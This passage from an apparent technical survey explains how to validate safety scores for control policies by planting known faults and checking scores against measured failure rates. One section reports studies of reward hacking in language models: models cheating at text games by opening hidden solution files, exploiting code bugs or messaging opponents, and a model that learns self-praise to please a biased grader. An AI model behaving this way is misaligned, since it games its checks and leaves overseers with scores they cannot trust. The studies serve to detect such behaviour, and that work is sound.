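cells, compared with 2,500 on the slice. At 1,000 steps per run and a million simulated steps per second, one run from each cell would take about two years. The corresponding calculation for the slice takes 2.5 seconds.

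Proofs can also require a lot of computation. Marzari and colleagues distinguish methods that check a single decision from those that follow the policy and environment over many steps. Single-step methods are more mature, but a policy can pass their checks at every step and still fail as small errors build up. Multi-step methods address this problem, but keeping their bounds tight over a long horizon requires splitting the states into smaller regions, and the number of regions grows exponentially in the worst case.

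Random sampling, as used for the basin share, avoids the need for a grid. For a system like the lander, a tester could record states from ordinary runs and add errors of a realistic size to all the continuous variables, which keeps the starting states close to those the policy reaches in practice. A slice is still useful for plotting what happens near one of these starting states.

### Faults planted on purpose

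Natural failures are hard to use for testing a score because someone has to find them first. A tester can instead add a known fault to a sound policy. On the lava floor, one could take a policy that always reaches the goal and change its moves in two neighbouring cells so that each leads to the other. Every start whose route passes through either cell then ends in a loop between them. The labelling program counts these starts exactly, and the tester can check whether ASAS rises with the count. In the lander, one could switch off the engine whenever the craft is in a narrow band to the left of the pad, then measure the failure rate by simulation.

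The tester should score the original policy too. If the score is just as high before the change, it is responding to something else.

Researchers have recently built this kind of test for language models. They plant faults in the environment or the reward instead of the policy, and test whether a monitor detects the model exploiting them. Pan and colleagues' Polynomaly had already provided labeled policies, but its labels were based on estimates of true reward, whereas planting a fault makes labeling nearly automatic.

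#### Loopholes that record their own use

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, added loopholes to text-based games such as Wordle and Battleship. The model plays through software that also gives it access to a simulated file system. In some games, the file system contains either a hidden file with the solution or source code with an exploitable bug. In two-player games, the model can find a file with the opponent's instructions or write text that the opponent will read.

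For each loophole, the software applies a fixed rule $h$ to every observation $o$ and action $a$, where $h(o, a) = 1$ if the action uses the loophole and 0 otherwise. No human or language model has to judge the transcript. The *hack rate* is the share of runs in which the model uses the loophole at least once. Roth and colleagues also report the model's win rate in games where it did not cheat, which distinguishes honest skill from success through the loophole.

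They tested twelve models on 21 games. The table gives the hack rates for four of the models and the average for all twelve.

| Model | Hidden solution | Bug in the code | Reading the opponent's instructions | Writing to the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% |
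| Average of all twelve | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% |

The models rank differently from column to column. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited the bug least often of the four but wrote to its opponent far more often than the others. A score validated on one kind of fault may therefore fail on another. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since each model played only five runs of each game. Five games contained a bug, so GPT-5.4's 28 per cent corresponds to 7 runs out of 25, with a standard error of 9 percentage points.

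In three of the games, most models also cheated more as the task became harder. A fault can therefore stay hidden in an easy test and appear only in a harder one, so a tester should vary the difficulty before labelling a policy harmless.

When models kept their memory across ten games of Wordle, they often needed several games to find the hidden solution. After using it once, they almost always used it again. The games in such a run are far from independent, so Roth and colleagues measure the hack rate per run.

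The labels record exactly whether a model opened a file, but not why. A model that opens the hidden solution while exploring gets the same label as one that was looking for it. The rules also miss any exploit that the designers did not plant.

#### A bias added to the judge

CHERRL is a test environment from Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. It covers training in which one language model writes answers and another grades them. The researchers add a known bias to the grade:

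$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + 0.5\, b.$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the answer has a certain irrelevant feature, such as self-praise, and 0 otherwise. The model trains on the biased grade, while the researchers track both grades. They used four such features on two sets of tasks, one for following instructions and one for health questions.

The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight combinations, although the bias was present in all eight. A tester therefore needs to confirm that a planted fault causes failures before counting it as a positive case. The other two combinations are useful for measuring false alarms, because a good detector should not flag them.

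The "unbiased" grade used to define the fault still comes from a language model and may have biases of its own. The researchers checked for harm with separate benchmarks that don't depend on that grade. On a test of instruction following, a model trained without the added bias scored 33.3, and the one that learned to praise itself scored 23.7. On a health benchmark, they scored 47.4 and 36.1.

CHERRL also identifies when each failure begins. The researchers define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which both the gap between the two grades and the share of top-scoring answers with the irrelevant feature reach set thresholds. They calculated the onset with twelve pairs of thresholds and took the most common result. For self-praise on the instruction-following tasks, the onset lay between steps 478 and 492 for all pairs. For a bias towards a certain format, it ranged from step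 301 to step 443. A detector that flagged the format bias at step 400 would be late under some thresholds and early under others, so the reported result should include the range.

### A protocol for validating a score

The following procedure would test ASAS, TASAS, MBR or any similar score for control policies:

1. Choose the horizon, the cell size, the threshold and the level for an alarm on one set of policies. Write them down and leave them unchanged for the main test.
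2. Collect a second set from several training runs, with different random seeds and, if possible, different algorithms. Include good policies, policies that fail naturally, and policies with planted faults next to their sound originals.
3. Define failure without reference to the score, then measure each policy's failure rate in separate runs. Use starts from the conditions of deployment.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the score and the failure rate. Do the same for a simple alternative, such as the average return or the basin share.
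5. Count the unsafe policies that the alarm misses and the safe ones that it flags.
6. Repeat the calculation with other horizons, cell sizes and thresholds, and report all the results.

The definition of failure in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* would work for the lander in step 3. That paper tested each finished agent 500 times. With 500 runs, failure rates of 1 and 3 per cent have standard errors of about 0.4 and 0.8 percentage points, so the tester can only just tell two such policies apart. Rarer failures require more runs or the directed searches described in an earlier section.

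The comparison in step 4 tests whether ASAS is needed to predict failures in deployment. Computing ASAS already requires many runs from many starts, and the share of those runs that reach the goal can be calculated without more runs. If that share predicts failure just as well, there is little reason to calculate ASAS for this purpose.

A small invented example shows why step 5 is needed as well.

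| Policy | Failure rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 0.00 |
| B | 1% | 0.06 |
| C | 3% | 0.02 |
| D | 8% | 0.01 |
| E | 20% | 0.90 |
| F | 45% | 3.20 |

Let $d$ be the difference between a policy's place in the two rankings. B is second by failure rate and fourth by score, D is fourth and second, and the others have the same place in both. The rank correlation for $n$ policies without ties is

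$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.77.$$

Despite this correlation, the score does not separate safe policies from unsafe ones if the operator accepts failure rates of up to 5 per cent. An alarm at a score of 1 flags F but misses D and E. An alarm at 0.05 flags E and F but also flags B, which is safe, and still misses D. Any alarm level low enough to flag D also flags B and C. Six policies are also too few to show that the score is related to failure. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would still occur about one time in ten.

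*Towards A Unified Policy Abstraction Theory and Representation Learning Approach* (2022) describes a larger set of 2,000 policies for the lander task, each with its average return over 200 runs. The researchers trained PPO agents at several update frequencies, with 20 random seeds for each, and collected policies with a wide range of returns. They wanted to predict the return of unfamiliar policies, but a similar collection would suit this test if someone also counted the crashes.

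Versions of a policy from the same training run tend to resemble one another, so 2,000 policies do not provide 2,000 independent tests. To estimate the uncertainty in the correlation, the tester can repeatedly resample whole training runs with replacement and recalculate the correlation each time. Resampling individual policies would make the result look more certain than it is. Because policies from the same run are similar, those used to choose the settings in step 1 must come from different training runs than those used in the main test.

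The repetitions in step 6 show whether the verdict depends on an arbitrary choice. A tester might double the horizon, halve the cell width and try thresholds of 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. With the original values included, that makes 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 results for each policy. Changing the threshold doesn't change the histogram, so it needs no new runs from the original starts, but TASAS needs restarts from any peaks that a lower threshold adds. If a policy counts as unsafe at one threshold and free of traps at the next, the tester should report both results with the policy's failure rate.
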